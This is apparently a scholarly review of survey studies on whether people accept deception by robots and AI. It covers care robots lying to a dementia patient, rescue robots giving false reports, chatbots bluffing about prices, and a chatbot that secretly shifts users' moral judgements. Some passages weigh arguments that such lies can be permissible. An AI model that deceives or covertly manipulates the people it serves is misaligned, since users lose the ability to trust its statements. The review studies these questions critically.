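Results from the robot and workplace studies are hard to compare because they used different questions and scales and covered very different dangers. Only 14% of answers accepted a robot's false praise for sorting pills, while participants in the workplace study rated the deceiver's behaviour at about 7 out of 10 for permissibility. Taken together, these numbers would mean that people object more to a robot that flatters a patient for the patient's own good than to an AI that misleads outsiders for its employer, and few people can hold that combination of views. The other three scenario studies differ from these two just as much.

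| | Chakraborti and Kambhampati | Kneer | Sarkadi and colleagues | Rosero and colleagues | Cruz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | Surveys in 2023, paper later |
| Respondents | 147 | 333 | 424 | 498 | 86, 82 and 78 |
| Participant's role | Deceiver, or judge of a robot | Onlooker | Beneficiary, target or onlooker | Onlooker | Judge of how to treat a learner |
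| Deceiver | Human or robot teammate | Human or robot receptionist | Human or AI worker | Robot | Human or robot teacher or opponent |
| Target | Human or robot teammate | Hotel guest | Participant or a stranger | Maria, Alex or Anita | Child or older adult |
| Beneficiary | The team | The manager, slightly | Participant, or another person or organisation | Maria in one story, unclear in the others | The learner |
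| Answer scale | Five steps of agreement | Yes or no; blame from 1 to 7 | 0 to 10 | −100 to 100; yes, no or not sure | Yes or no, with confidence |
| Human baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in the pilot | Yes, in a separate survey |
| Main result | Opinions split; more acceptance when a robot is the target | 92% say the human lied, and 92% say the robot did | Human and AI rated almost alike | People approve of the lie to Maria and disapprove of the recording and the complaint | Most reject deception in dangerous tasks; games divide people |

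Averages from studies that used different answer scales are not comparable, even after conversion to a common scale. Maria's robot scored an average of 22.7 on a slider from −100 to 100, which is 61% of the way up. About the same average would result if everyone mildly approved, or if 61% of people chose +100 and the rest chose −100. A yes-or-no question would produce 100% approval in the first case and 61% in the second. Comparisons within a study are more reliable because participants used the same scale.

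### Human and machine deceivers

Four of the five studies compared a human deceiver with a machine in their main surveys, and they mostly found little difference between the two. The workplace study has the most precise estimate. Its confidence interval excludes any average difference in permissibility larger than about a sixth of a standard deviation in either direction.

The board game with a child is the main exception. Participants accepted the deception in 71% of answers about a human and 51% of answers about a robot. If those answers reflect an underlying scale of approval, the gap is about half a standard deviation, far outside the workplace study's interval. But when each participant counts only once, the margin of error includes gaps as small as about 6 percentage points, or 0.15 standard deviations, so the two results could still be compatible. Even if they do differ, both could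 be right, because the workplace study averaged five stories and the game is only one.

The other exceptions also depend on the story. In their pilot, Rosero and colleagues found differences in opposite directions for the false complaint and the lie to Maria, and Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed the human more after serious harm. Readers may see a familiar motive or duty in the human's behaviour that they don't see in the machine's. If so, the average difference across many stories could stay near zero even with larger samples, and researchers would learn more by finding out which stories produce a difference.

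### Machines and people as targets

Participants in the rescue study were more willing to mislead a robot than a person, though the evidence was weak. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked a larger sample of 589 American adults to rate short descriptions of several ways of deceiving a machine. The scale ran from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. Lying to a personal AI assistant about one's preferences to get different recommendations received an average rating of 3.89, and deceiving an AI about one's identity when asking for personal advice averaged 3.72.

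These averages are just below neutral, whereas about 60% of the rescue participants who imagined a robot teammate approved of giving it a false explanation. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the lies were different. The rescue lie helped a team find earthquake victims, and its wording encouraged agreement, while the lie to the assistant helped only the user and was described as deliberate lying.

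People were much stricter about a company deceiving an AI during development about its intended use, which they rated 2.44 on average, than about a person lying to an assistant. Perceived risk probably explains more of this gap than perceived dishonesty does. When Eriksson and colleagues asked which qualities applied to each action, 59% of participants called the company's deception risky, compared with 21% for the personal lie. The shares who ticked "dishonest" were closer, at 78% and 71%. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference in risk accounts for about 0.8 of the 1.45 points between the two ratings, and the difference in dishonesty for about 0.2. These figures are rough because the model rests on only 20 descriptions of ways to treat AI, but they suggest that people were thinking about what a misled AI might do to others.

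Deceiving a machine can also cost a person or company money, as when a customer gets a refund by falsely telling a shop's chatbot that a parcel never arrived. In *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute such behaviour to consumers expecting to feel less guilt when they deal with a machine instead of a person. This finding is about what people are likely to do, while the ratings of 3.89 and 3.72 are about what they find acceptable. Someone could lie to a chatbot without much guilt and still rate the lie as slightly wrong.

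Participants may judge the deception of a person differently when they are the person deceived. The workplace study found no clear difference, but most of Berridge and colleagues' respondents were uncomfortable with the idea of being deceived about a companion themselves. The two studies can't settle the question because the first measured permissibility and the second measured discomfort.

Research on hotel chatbots also measures how customers themselves react. According to Texas A&M (2026), customers react most negatively when a chatbot seems deceptive, intrusive, or either inaccurate or unreliable. Their discomfort can make them abandon or delay a booking. Readers of Kneer's hotel story, by contrast, were not trying to book a room. A guest who receives a wrong price may also not know whether the chatbot made a mistake or deceived them.

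### Who benefits, and what could go wrong

People seem more likely to accept deception when it is meant to help the person deceived, but that motive is not always enough. They approved of the lie to Maria and disapproved of the secret recording, which seemed to serve someone else. Most people also rejected the false praise for sorting pills, even though it was meant to help the person praised.

Only the workplace study changed who benefited from the deception while keeping the rest of the story much the same. It made almost no difference whether the participant or a stranger benefited, but the person deceived never did. None of the five studies compared two versions of one story in which the same lie helps the person deceived in one and the deceiver's employer in the other. Researchers would need that comparison to find out how much a kind motive matters.

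Findings about danger are more consistent. Cruz and colleagues' participants were much more willing to deceive an older adult about a game than about pills. Eriksson and colleagues found the same tendency across their descriptions, most of which did not involve deception. The more people ticked "risky" for an action, the less acceptable it was on average, whether it was a personal use of AI, an organisation's use of AI, or a way of treating an AI. With the other qualities held constant, an action that everyone called risky would score between 1 and 2 points lower than one that nobody called risky.

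The rescue study seems not to fit this pattern. Opinion about the lie was evenly divided, even though a false all-clear could leave someone under the rubble. But the story described the lie as helping the team and never mentioned that a victim might be missed, whereas the danger in the pill story was hard to overlook. The danger that readers notice may matter more than the danger a careful analyst could find.

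### Discovery and literal truth

Only the rescue study tested whether people judge a deception differently when it is expected to be discovered. Expected discovery changed their judgments of the false explanation given to a human, but hardly changed their judgments of the false all-clear. Sarkadi and colleagues asked all participants to assume the deception was discovered when assigning responsibility, so their study has no undiscovered version for comparison.

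Cruz and colleagues' stories offer an indirect comparison, because the child is certain to discover the swimming lie and the patient may never discover the false praise. In all three surveys, people were slightly more lenient about the swimming lie, although they should have been stricter about it if the prospect of discovery always made deception less acceptable. The two stories differ in too many other ways for this to show that discovery is unimportant.

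The studies can't show how much literal truth matters either. The misleading advertisement contained no false statement, and the workplace stories received fairly high ratings. In the rescue study, when the teammate was human, the most popular choice was an explanation that was true but that the planner hadn't used. Both results suggest that people tolerate misleading truths. But people disapproved most strongly of the robot that filmed Alex, which also made no false statement. Kneer varied whether the receptionist's statement was true, but not whether the receptionist believed it. Nobody has compared a lie with a deliberately misleading truth that has the same target, purpose and consequences.

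### One story in sixteen versions

A factorial design could separate these influences. In a factorial design, researchers choose several features of a story, called factors, and write a version for every combination of them. For example, suppose a travel assistant steers a client away from an earlier train. The story could have four factors with two options each:

- The assistant is a human or an AI.
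- It says "The earlier train is full", which is false, or "The earlier train often sells out", which is true but misleading because there are seats today.
- It wants to spare the client a crowded journey, or to earn its agency a commission on the later train.
- If the later train is delayed, the client will miss a film or a hospital appointment.

Four factors with two options each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of the scenario. Researchers randomly assign each participant to one version and ask how acceptable the assistant's behaviour was. The assistant is an AI in eight versions and a human in the other eight, and the other three factors are balanced between the two sets. Any difference between the average ratings of the two sets, beyond chance, must therefore come from whether the assistant is an AI or a human.

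The number of participants depends on the smallest difference that the researchers want to detect. If that difference is d standard deviations and each group has n people, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. A result is significant at the usual level when the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of this, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in all. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

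n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations requires 16 / 0.09, or about 180 people in each group. Detecting half that difference requires four times as many. Rosero and colleagues planned for only 130 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3, which would have given them about a two-in-three chance of detecting it when comparing two groups. They ended up with more than 160 per group, and the differences in approval were much larger than 0.3.

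With about 180 people on each side of a comparison, the train study would need 360 participants, or about 23 for each version. The same participants can test all four factors because each version combines all four. For example, everyone who reads about an AI also reads either a lie or a misleading truth. Four separate experiments would need more than 1,400 people.

Researchers may also want to know whether one factor changes the effect of another, which is called an interaction. For example, people might be stricter with an AI than with a human only when the client could miss a hospital appointment. To test for an interaction, researchers compare two differences, each based on half the sample, so the result has twice the standard error of a simple comparison. Detecting an interaction of 0.3 standard deviations therefore takes four times as many people, again more than 1,400. Needing such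 a large sample is a serious drawback, because the exceptions among the existing studies suggest that researchers most need to understand interactions.

Sixteen versions of the train story would still be one story, so Simonsohn's advice implies that researchers should vary the same factors in at least four other stories.

### Many short descriptions

Eriksson and colleagues gave up detail to cover more cases. They wrote 100 descriptions of about a sentence each, half about personal life and half about organisations. Each participant rated 12 descriptions chosen at random from one of the two halves, which gave each description about 70 ratings. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of around 1.8 points, the margin of error for each average was about 0.4. With that margin, an average of 3.89 can't be distinguished from neutral, but the ratings still show that participants found lying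 to an assistant more acceptable than deceiving an AI during development.

The main advantage of using many descriptions is that researchers can look for patterns across them. Participants ticked whether each action was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. Eriksson and colleagues then predicted each description's average acceptability from these answers, using a model fitted to the other 99. The predictions explained 91% of the variation in acceptability between descriptions. Using only risk and benefit, the model explained 70%, so including dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability improved the predictions.

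The 91% figure probably overstates how much of the variation in acceptability the qualities explain, because the same people ticked the qualities just before rating acceptability. Someone who dislikes an action may tick every negative quality. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues measured each action's qualities by giving equal weight to people who accepted the action and people who rejected it. On this stricter test, the qualities explained 47% of the variation. Researchers could avoid the problem by asking one group about the qualities and another about acceptability.

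Short descriptions also leave participants to fill in missing details. Someone who reads only that a company deceives an AI has to guess why, so two participants may judge quite different events. To study machine deception, researchers could start with a hundred one-sentence cases to find out which features seem to matter, then test those features in a few detailed factorial stories.

### Judgements that shift

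The same wording can get different answers in different surveys, as it did with Cruz and colleagues' robot swimming teacher. The five studies also span several years in which many people began to use AI. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting of its uses (r = 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A survey from 2018 might therefore get different answers if it were repeated today, although the correlation may instead arise because people who already like AI use it more.

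Conversations with AI may also change people's moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral people's behaviour was in short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness when it was below.

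Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot had argued for. Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, the average for scenarios in which it had argued for leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 at the second visit. For the 26 people with scenarios in which it had argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Average ratings of the neutral scenarios hardly changed. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the end of the conversation and the second visit were not statistically significant.

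Part of the shift could be regression to the mean rather than persuasion. People who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a less extreme one next time, and the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to drift anyway. The neutral scenarios don't fully control for this, because their ratings averaged near the middle of the scale, where upward and downward drift would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have been a stronger test.

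*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), which reports an earlier experiment, also found that a chatbot's advice influenced moral judgements, even when people knew it came from a chatbot. Participants underestimated the effect. Neither experiment was about deception by machines, but opinions on that could be at least as easy to change, since few people have had reason to form firm ones. If popular chatbots tended to defend white lies by AI, a survey would record their influence as public opinion, and a larger sample would not remove it.

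### Countries and languages

Kneer, Sarkadi and colleagues, and Cruz and colleagues recruited only in the United States, and none of the five studies compared countries. Their results may not apply elsewhere, since answers to other moral dilemmas vary between groups. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites a study that gave bilingual students, whose first language was Persian, a version of the trolley problem. About 27% chose to push a man in front of the trolley, 34% to flip a switch, and 39% to do nothing. English participants more often chose to save more lives by acting, while Persian participants favoured doing nothing.

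People in some countries may choose high numbers on rating scales more often than people in others, and a comparison of attitudes to deceptive machines would have to allow for this. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by comparing differences within each country, such as whether ratings of deception about a game and deception about pills differ as much in Japan as in the United States. They would also need to check the translations, because the everyday words for "lie" and "deceive" may not cover the same cases in every language.

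### Language models in place of participants

A language model could rate all 16 versions of the train story in seconds at almost no cost, so some researchers have proposed using models instead of people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues tested this idea by comparing the predictions of two OpenAI models with the average ratings of 940 people for 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. One model used only 9 different scores and the other 16, while the human averages had 57 different values.

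Correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so it can be high even when the errors are large. A model that doubled every human rating would correlate perfectly with those ratings and still be wrong about almost every case.

Newer models come closer to human ratings. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 727 Americans on 144 scenarios, rated from −4 to 4. Correlations ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. GPT-5's typical error was about one point, while Qwen-3-32B's was about three quarters of a point, despite its slightly lower correlation. Dillion and colleagues reasonably point out that even two groups of people never match exactly, but the averages from two random halves of the human sample differed by about a quarter of a point, considerably less than the models' errors.

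An error of that size would obscure the differences that scenario studies of deception usually look for. It would matter less if a model made the same error about the human and robot versions of a story, because the errors would cancel out. That depends on whether the model reacts to a small change in wording as people do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of 30 scenarios. People gave an average rating of −2.9 to someone who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" and 0.5 when the words were "to shave him". GPT-4's rating changed only from −3.9 to −3.8.

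Dillion and colleagues object that some of the new scenarios made little sense, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. That criticism is fair, but the scenario about shaving an elder is clear. Even on Dillion and colleagues' own, clearer rewordings, the models did slightly worse than on the originals, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 instead of 0.97 to 0.98. The latest models may well do better than any of those tested, but a researcher can't know that a model is right about a new story without asking people, which removes much of the saving. Schröder and colleagues recommend asking people for every new use.

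Models can also react to wording changes that have little effect on people. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which researchers reworded dilemmas without changing their logic. The models' answers shifted with the phrasing of the yes-or-no question, while the answers of 474 people stayed fairly stable. A model might therefore respond differently to two versions of a deception story for reasons unrelated to deception.

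Models can reproduce people's average answer more easily than their disagreement. In the rescue study, people split into two groups over the false all-clear, so a model that predicted a neutral answer would match the median but not most people's answers. Researchers have often tried to imitate a sample of people by asking a model the same question hundreds of times. Dillion and colleagues found that this was one of the worst methods they tried, because the answers varied too little. Asking the model to estimate the spread of human answers, or the share of people who would choose each one, usually worked better.

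Models are also a poor substitute for surveys in other countries. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that models tend to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of other societies. Dillion and colleagues found a less regular pattern when two models predicted average answers to questions about family life in 32 countries. Both did well for the United States and Italy and badly for France and Japan, while one was most accurate for India and South Africa. When that model was used to imitate individual people based on their age, religion and other details, India and South Africa were among its five worst countries.

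For now, models are more useful for checking a questionnaire than for answering it. Dillion and colleagues found that models could estimate which scenarios would confuse people, and suggested using the models to find unclear items before a survey begins. This check might have caught the misworded statement about the blocked path in the rescue study.

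## Whether public acceptance can justify machines that deceive

Even a perfect survey would show only which deceptions people accept, not which ones are right. It is easy to confuse the two. In an article about Rosero and colleagues' study, QUT, an Australian university, asked whether a robot should be allowed to lie for the greater good and reported that, according to the study, the answer is "yes – in some cases". But the study had found that participants, on average, approved of one robot's lie to Maria.

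Written out in full, the argument from approval to permission needs several premises:

1. Most participants accept the lie in the story.
2. The people whom a real machine would affect would judge the lie as the participants did.
3. The real lie would resemble the one in the story in every way that matters morally.
4. If most of the people affected would accept a lie, a machine may tell it.
5. Therefore, a real machine may tell this lie.

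Only the first premise is a survey result. The second and third concern external validity, and researchers can partly test them with other samples and more realistic studies. The fourth is a moral claim, which a survey can't establish. Even if most people said that majority acceptance makes a lie permissible, that would convince only people who already think majorities settle moral questions.

Danaher raises a similar objection to relying on experiments by Malle and colleagues, which suggest that people expect robots to give consequences more weight than humans do. Supporters of robot deception could cite these experiments to argue that people will expect robots to lie for the greater good, or even demand it. Danaher replies that the experiments used trolley-style dilemmas, so their results may not apply to companion robots. He adds that finding out what attitudes people have doesn't establish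 what attitudes they ought to have.

### Why public judgement might still count

The best reason to ask the public is that machines work among people who already have norms about deception. People in a care home or on a rescue team consider some evasions ordinary and others unforgivable. They know the difference better than a programmer does, and they will have to live with the machine. Chakraborti and Kambhampati add that better algorithms won't solve the problem. They call for people to confront the ethics of such machines collectively, and offer their survey as a first step.

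Designers' intuitions are also poor evidence. A developer who decides that a white lie would be better for users is relying on a single opinion, and may have something to gain. Chakraborti and Kambhampati warn that commercial devices are likely to favour their makers' profits, even where this conflicts with what customers expect. The judgement of several hundred strangers would be better than a developer's hunch alone, but developers can also consult ethical arguments, evidence of harm, and the wishes of the particular person the machine will serve.

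These considerations support a weaker claim than the fourth premise. Strong disapproval is a good reason not to build a machine, because it suggests that many people would object if the machine deceived them. Approval is weaker evidence in favor of building one, because onlookers' approval doesn't mean that the person deceived has consented. A manufacturer should therefore give more weight to the anger at the robot that filmed Alex than to the approval of the lie to Maria.

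The fourth premise also gives no guidance when there is no majority. Chakraborti and Kambhampati mention the Moral Machine website when they point out that most real situations involve several people with conflicting values, which makes it hard to say what aligning a machine with human values would mean. Their own participants split into two camps over the false all-clear, with no majority for a machine to follow.

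### Majorities and onlookers

Majorities can also be wrong, and medicine offers an example. Chakraborti and Kambhampati quote an ancient Hippocratic text that tells doctors to conceal most things from patients and to reveal nothing about their present or future condition. In the nineteenth century, the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that patients have no more right to all the truth their doctor knows than to all the medicine in his saddlebag. A survey at the time might well have found that most people approved of such concealment, but support has since fallen considerably among both doctors and patients. Unless changes in medicine explain the whole difference, one of the two majorities must be mistaken, and surveys of approval can't show which one.

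Onlookers are in an especially weak position to give permission because they lose nothing by the lie. If 60% of adults approve of lying to people with severe dementia, almost none of them will hear such a lie from a robot soon, if ever. Some may be thinking of the relief they would feel as relatives.

Asking the person who would be deceived is better, though Maria can no longer give an informed answer. Someone newly diagnosed with dementia could say in advance whether a robot may tell them comforting falsehoods, and about which subjects. Some would probably refuse, given the discomfort that Berridge and colleagues found.

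### When doctors deceive patients

Chakraborti and Kambhampati say the doctor-patient relationship is perhaps the only human one in which people consider lies acceptable or useful, and sometimes necessary. They say doctors deceive mainly to hide mistakes, which has little to do with the greater good, or because bad news might demoralise a patient and slow the recovery. In the second case, as in the rescue robot's, the deceiver knows more than the target and decides what is useful for the target to hear. Chakraborti and Kambhampati admit that their own position on robots is similarly patronising.

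Placebos are the strongest medical argument for deception. A doctor who prescribes a pill with no active ingredient can sometimes relieve a patient's symptoms, but only if the patient trusts the doctor. The ethical guidance that Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe limits placebos to rare cases where the condition often responds to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs some prescription. The lie to Maria and the false all-clear would both fail a similar test, because an honest alternative was available.

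Deception by machines also raises the problem of consent. Courts have long held surgeons liable for treating patients without their informed consent. In an English case from 1767, a surgeon was held liable for rebreaking a patient's badly set leg without permission. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon was held liable for failing to mention a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation if she had known. Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask whether a user could consent to being deceived by a machine, what the user agreement would look like, and what the courts would say if the deception went wrong.

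A general clause such as "this assistant may sometimes mislead you for your own good" would disclose the policy, but users still wouldn't know which statements to doubt. A narrower agreement might work better. For example, rescuers could agree during training that an AI teammate may simplify its explanations while there are victims to find, and will explain fully afterwards. They would then know when its explanations might not be the whole truth.

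Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge that the comparison with medicine has limits. A patient usually depends on a doctor for a while and expects to regain independence after recovering, and the doctor may withhold a truth to help that recovery. Relationships between people and machines generally have no such goal. An assistant that hides facts from its user for years isn't returning the user to independence and may be making the user more dependent.

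### One lie and a policy of lying

A scenario usually contains one lie, but a developer who permits that lie permits it wherever the same software runs. The philosopher Sissela Bok, whom Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite, describes the damage that builds up across many such deceptions as cumulative harm. For example, each placebo may help a patient, but as people learn that doctors prescribe placebos, trust declines and the placebos stop working.

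A machine that deceives some people can also harm those it tells the truth. Suppose 1,000 people ask a medical assistant whether their scans are clear, and 900 scans are clear and 100 are not. If the assistant is honest, everyone who hears "clear" can rely on it. If it hides the bad news from 50 of the 100 to spare them distress, it says "clear" to 950 people and misleads 50 of them, or about 5%. Once the policy is known, the 900 people whose scans are clear can no longer be sure of their results either. If it lied to all 100, everyone would hear "clear" and learn nothing from the answer.

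A survey about one frightened patient would capture the benefit of the lie but not this loss. The developer could avoid the loss by keeping the policy secret, but would then be deceiving all 1,000 people about what the assistant does. The kind lie about the outside world would then depend on what Danaher calls hidden state deception.

Other researchers expect the damage to spread beyond a single product. Zhan, Xu and Sarkadi (2023), in *Deceptive AI Ecosystems*, warn that misleading chatbots could, at the extreme, leave a community without shared trust. They focus mainly on unintended falsehoods, such as invented academic references, and give examples but don't measure the effect. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) also argues that the long-term consequences of robot deception deserve more attention. None of the five scenario studies asked about these consequences, apart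 from the rescue study's question about a teammate who finds out.

### Purposes, effects and loyalty

Philosophers disagree about what makes a machine's deception wrong, and surveys matter to their theories in different ways. Isaac and Bridewell defend some machine deception in their 2017 chapter *White Lies on Silver Tongues*. According to Danaher, they hold that a robot may break the norms of conversation when this serves a greater good, which can include getting along smoothly with people.

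Surveys could help with part of this theory by showing which standards people expect a robot to follow in a given conversation, but they can't show which purposes are good enough to justify deception. For example, a robot might sound equally polite whether it flattered its owner to keep the peace or to sell a subscription.

Sharkey and Sharkey, in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, judge deception by its effects on individuals and society, regardless of intent. They point to baby dolls, made as children's toys, that carers give to people with dementia. Some people come to believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it, and give up their own bed so that it can sleep well. Good intentions therefore don't show that a false belief is harmless.

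Sharkey and Sharkey oppose only some robot deception. They accept that it can be entertaining, and cite evidence that robot pets such as the seal Paro can improve the well-being of vulnerable people. Their position falls between two others they describe. Sparrow argues that an imaginary relationship with a robot is wrong in itself, because it violates a duty to see the world as it is. Sorell and Draper hold that deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver manipulates someone for the deceiver's own benefit.

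Sharkey and Sharkey would care most about how the robot affects Maria's life over time. Her family might visit less often because they think the robot meets her need for company. Because it seems to understand her, staff might trust it with decisions it can't make well. People who read a paragraph about one afternoon can't know whether either will happen.

They therefore want manufacturers to bear the burden of proof, as drug companies do. Robots for young children or vulnerable older people would be prohibited unless there was convincing evidence that these machines improve well-being. A high approval rating would not meet that standard, just as a drug company can't prove that a pill is safe by showing that the public likes the idea of it. The drawback is that people who might benefit from a comforting robot would have to wait for the evidence.

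Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, also takes a middle position, concluding that a robot's deception can sometimes be permissible and even called for. Matthias bases the conditions for permissible deception on how it affects users' trust and autonomy. Having meant no harm does not excuse a designer. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Matthias argues that a machine that says "I love you" necessarily deceives, because it does not feel love, and that its makers may foresee this deception without intending it.

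Danaher would hold Maria's robot to the same standard as a nurse, even if surveys find that people apply different standards to them. This is plausible for a single lie but less convincing for a policy, because a nurse can consider how Maria is feeling that day, whereas a manufacturer may install the same rule in thousands of homes.

Danaher thinks companion robots owe loyalty to their users rather than to the manufacturer, because users share experiences with them. This loyalty doesn't require complete honesty. Danaher expects that people will want their robots to deceive outsiders for them, much as a father might conceal his son's vandalism. Surveys of users alone could therefore produce a misleading majority, since many owners might approve of a robot that lies for them but object when other people's robots do the same.

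### Lies about prices and lies about airbags

In *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, Kim, Lu and colleagues (2021) give public expectations a more direct ethical role. On their account, a lie is wrong if it breaches trust that the speaker has invited. A speaker invites trust when social conventions make it reasonable for the listener to believe that the speaker promises, openly or implicitly, not to lie.

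In one example, a used-car dealer says that nobody can buy a certain car in the area for less than $25,000, then offers it for $24,500. The customer claims to have a budget of $20,000. Both are lying about the price they would accept, but each expects the other to do so. But if the dealer instead falsely said that mechanics had recently certified the airbags, the lie would breach the customer's trust, because customers have good reason to rely on statements about safety.

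*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* includes an economic model of the first kind of lie. In slightly simplified form, suppose that v is the lowest price a dealer would accept and that the dealer's chatbot overstates it by b, so it announces v + b. A buyer who expects an exaggeration of b̂ subtracts that amount. The buyer also has an estimate from other sources, w, and gives the chatbot's statement a weight of a, between 0 and 1. The buyer's final estimate is:

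a(v + b − b̂) + (1 − a)w

Each extra dollar of exaggeration raises this estimate by *a* dollars. Exaggeration also harms the dealer, for example by damaging its reputation, so the dealer gains from exaggerating more only until the harm from the next dollar of exaggeration would equal *a* dollars. If buyers know how much exaggeration to expect, *b̂* equals *b*, so the two cancel out and nobody is fooled. A chatbot that never exaggerated would do worse, because buyers would subtract the usual amount anyway and might walk away from a fair deal.

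The conclusion depends on buyers knowing what to expect. Suppose the chatbot overstates the lowest price by $1,000, and a buyer gives its statement half the weight when estimating that price. A buyer who thinks chatbots don't lie about prices will overestimate it by $500. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people might trust a negotiating chatbot on every subject, including price, even though they wouldn't trust a human dealer. They also note that a chatbot can't give the nonverbal signals that often help people decide whom to trust.

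Surveys are useful here because they can measure what people expect. Kim and colleagues suggest asking participants how strongly they believe that a price is the seller's lowest, or how surprised they would be to learn that another buyer had received a better offer. The answers may vary by country. Kim and colleagues think a lie about price that is permissible in the United States could be wrong in Scandinavia, where people may expect both sides to be open about their interests from the start.

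These questions differ from asking whether a lie is acceptable, and the answers could conflict. Participants approved of the lie to Maria on average, but she had sincerely asked her carer a question and had no reason to suspect a bluff, so the lie looks wrong by the trust-based test. None of the five studies directly measured whether participants thought the target had good reason to expect the truth.

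If a company's chatbots lied so often that nobody believed them, their lies would no longer breach any trust, so under this test the company's past dishonesty would seem to make further lies permissible. Kim and colleagues accept that their account may have counterexamples. This one suggests that the account needs an additional rule against destroying trust that people had good reason to give.

### How the results reach designers

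Sreedharan and colleagues have already cited the rescue study in a textbook as evidence that lay users are open to lies that help the team. They do so just after explaining how a machine could generate such lies. They suggest, for example, using a language model to invent new facts that fit with what the listener already knows. They say they won't investigate the moral problems.

The researchers don't claim that the survey makes lying permissible. In their preface, they doubt whether people want AI to tell white lies, and say that machines should not use their models of people's minds to cause harm intentionally. Still, a student who looks to the survey for guidance on whether to build a machine that deceives will find the opinions of 147 online workers and no ethical argument. The workers also weren't rescuers, who would have to rely on a teammate's reports.

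A developer could instead require honesty even when the public would accept a lie. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest AI system as one that avoids asserting anything it doesn't believe. A truthful system mostly avoids false statements, especially negligent falsehoods, which it should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. A sincere mistake can therefore violate truthfulness but not honesty.

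Maria's robot would break both rules, even if its purpose was kind. But the same paper defines a lie as a false statement chosen for the speaker's benefit with little regard for the truth, so the robot's answer might not count as a lie. A developer who banned only lies in this sense would allow comforting falsehoods that a requirement of honesty would rule out.

The misleading advertisement about the quarter-kilo pack passes both rules because every statement in it is true. *Truthful AI* proposes a partial remedy called truthfulness amplification, in which users ask a truthful system whether an earlier statement was misleading. A shopper who asked whether the smaller pack was really better value would get a correct answer. The remedy doesn't help people who never think to ask, and they are the ones the advertisement is most likely to fool.

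Under a strict rule against deception, a chatbot can't bluff about prices, so if Kim and colleagues are right, it may lose deals that would have benefited both sides. But users can rely on the rule without guessing whether the chatbot is trying to deceive them, and the chatbot can still stay silent, be tactful or change the subject.

### From quick ratings to deliberation

A rating records what someone thinks after a few minutes with a story. In deliberation, people consider opposing arguments and have a chance to reconsider, and they can be asked to judge a policy instead of a single act. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of deliberation in an experiment with 746 Americans. They divided budgets for AI safety among four priorities. On privacy, for instance, the priorities included limits on government surveillance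 and personal ownership of data. The experiment was not about honesty, but its method could be used to study it.

Each participant tried three processes in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. On a 10-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for having a representative and 6.1 for the single system.

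People also changed their minds after the direct discussion, moving an average of 15.4% of their budget from one priority to another, compared with 13.9% when an agent spoke for them (p = 0.004). No group simply answered twice, so some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency. The difference between the two processes is better evidence that discussion had a small effect, but it doesn't show that anyone's views improved.

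Anthis and colleagues had first asked AI agents representing simulated people for written policies, but the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Discussions of honesty could easily end as quickly, because almost anyone can endorse a statement such as "AI should not deceive people in harmful ways" without deciding what Maria's robot should say. The budgets worked better because more money for one priority meant less for another. A deliberation about care robots could likewise make people choose between a ban on all false statements, lies only with the patient's advance consent, and lies whenever a carer approves. People with early dementia and their relatives should be among those who choose.

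The procedure can also favour some participants over others. In nearly 6,000 simulated budget discussions, agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Four in five of the human participants were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system.

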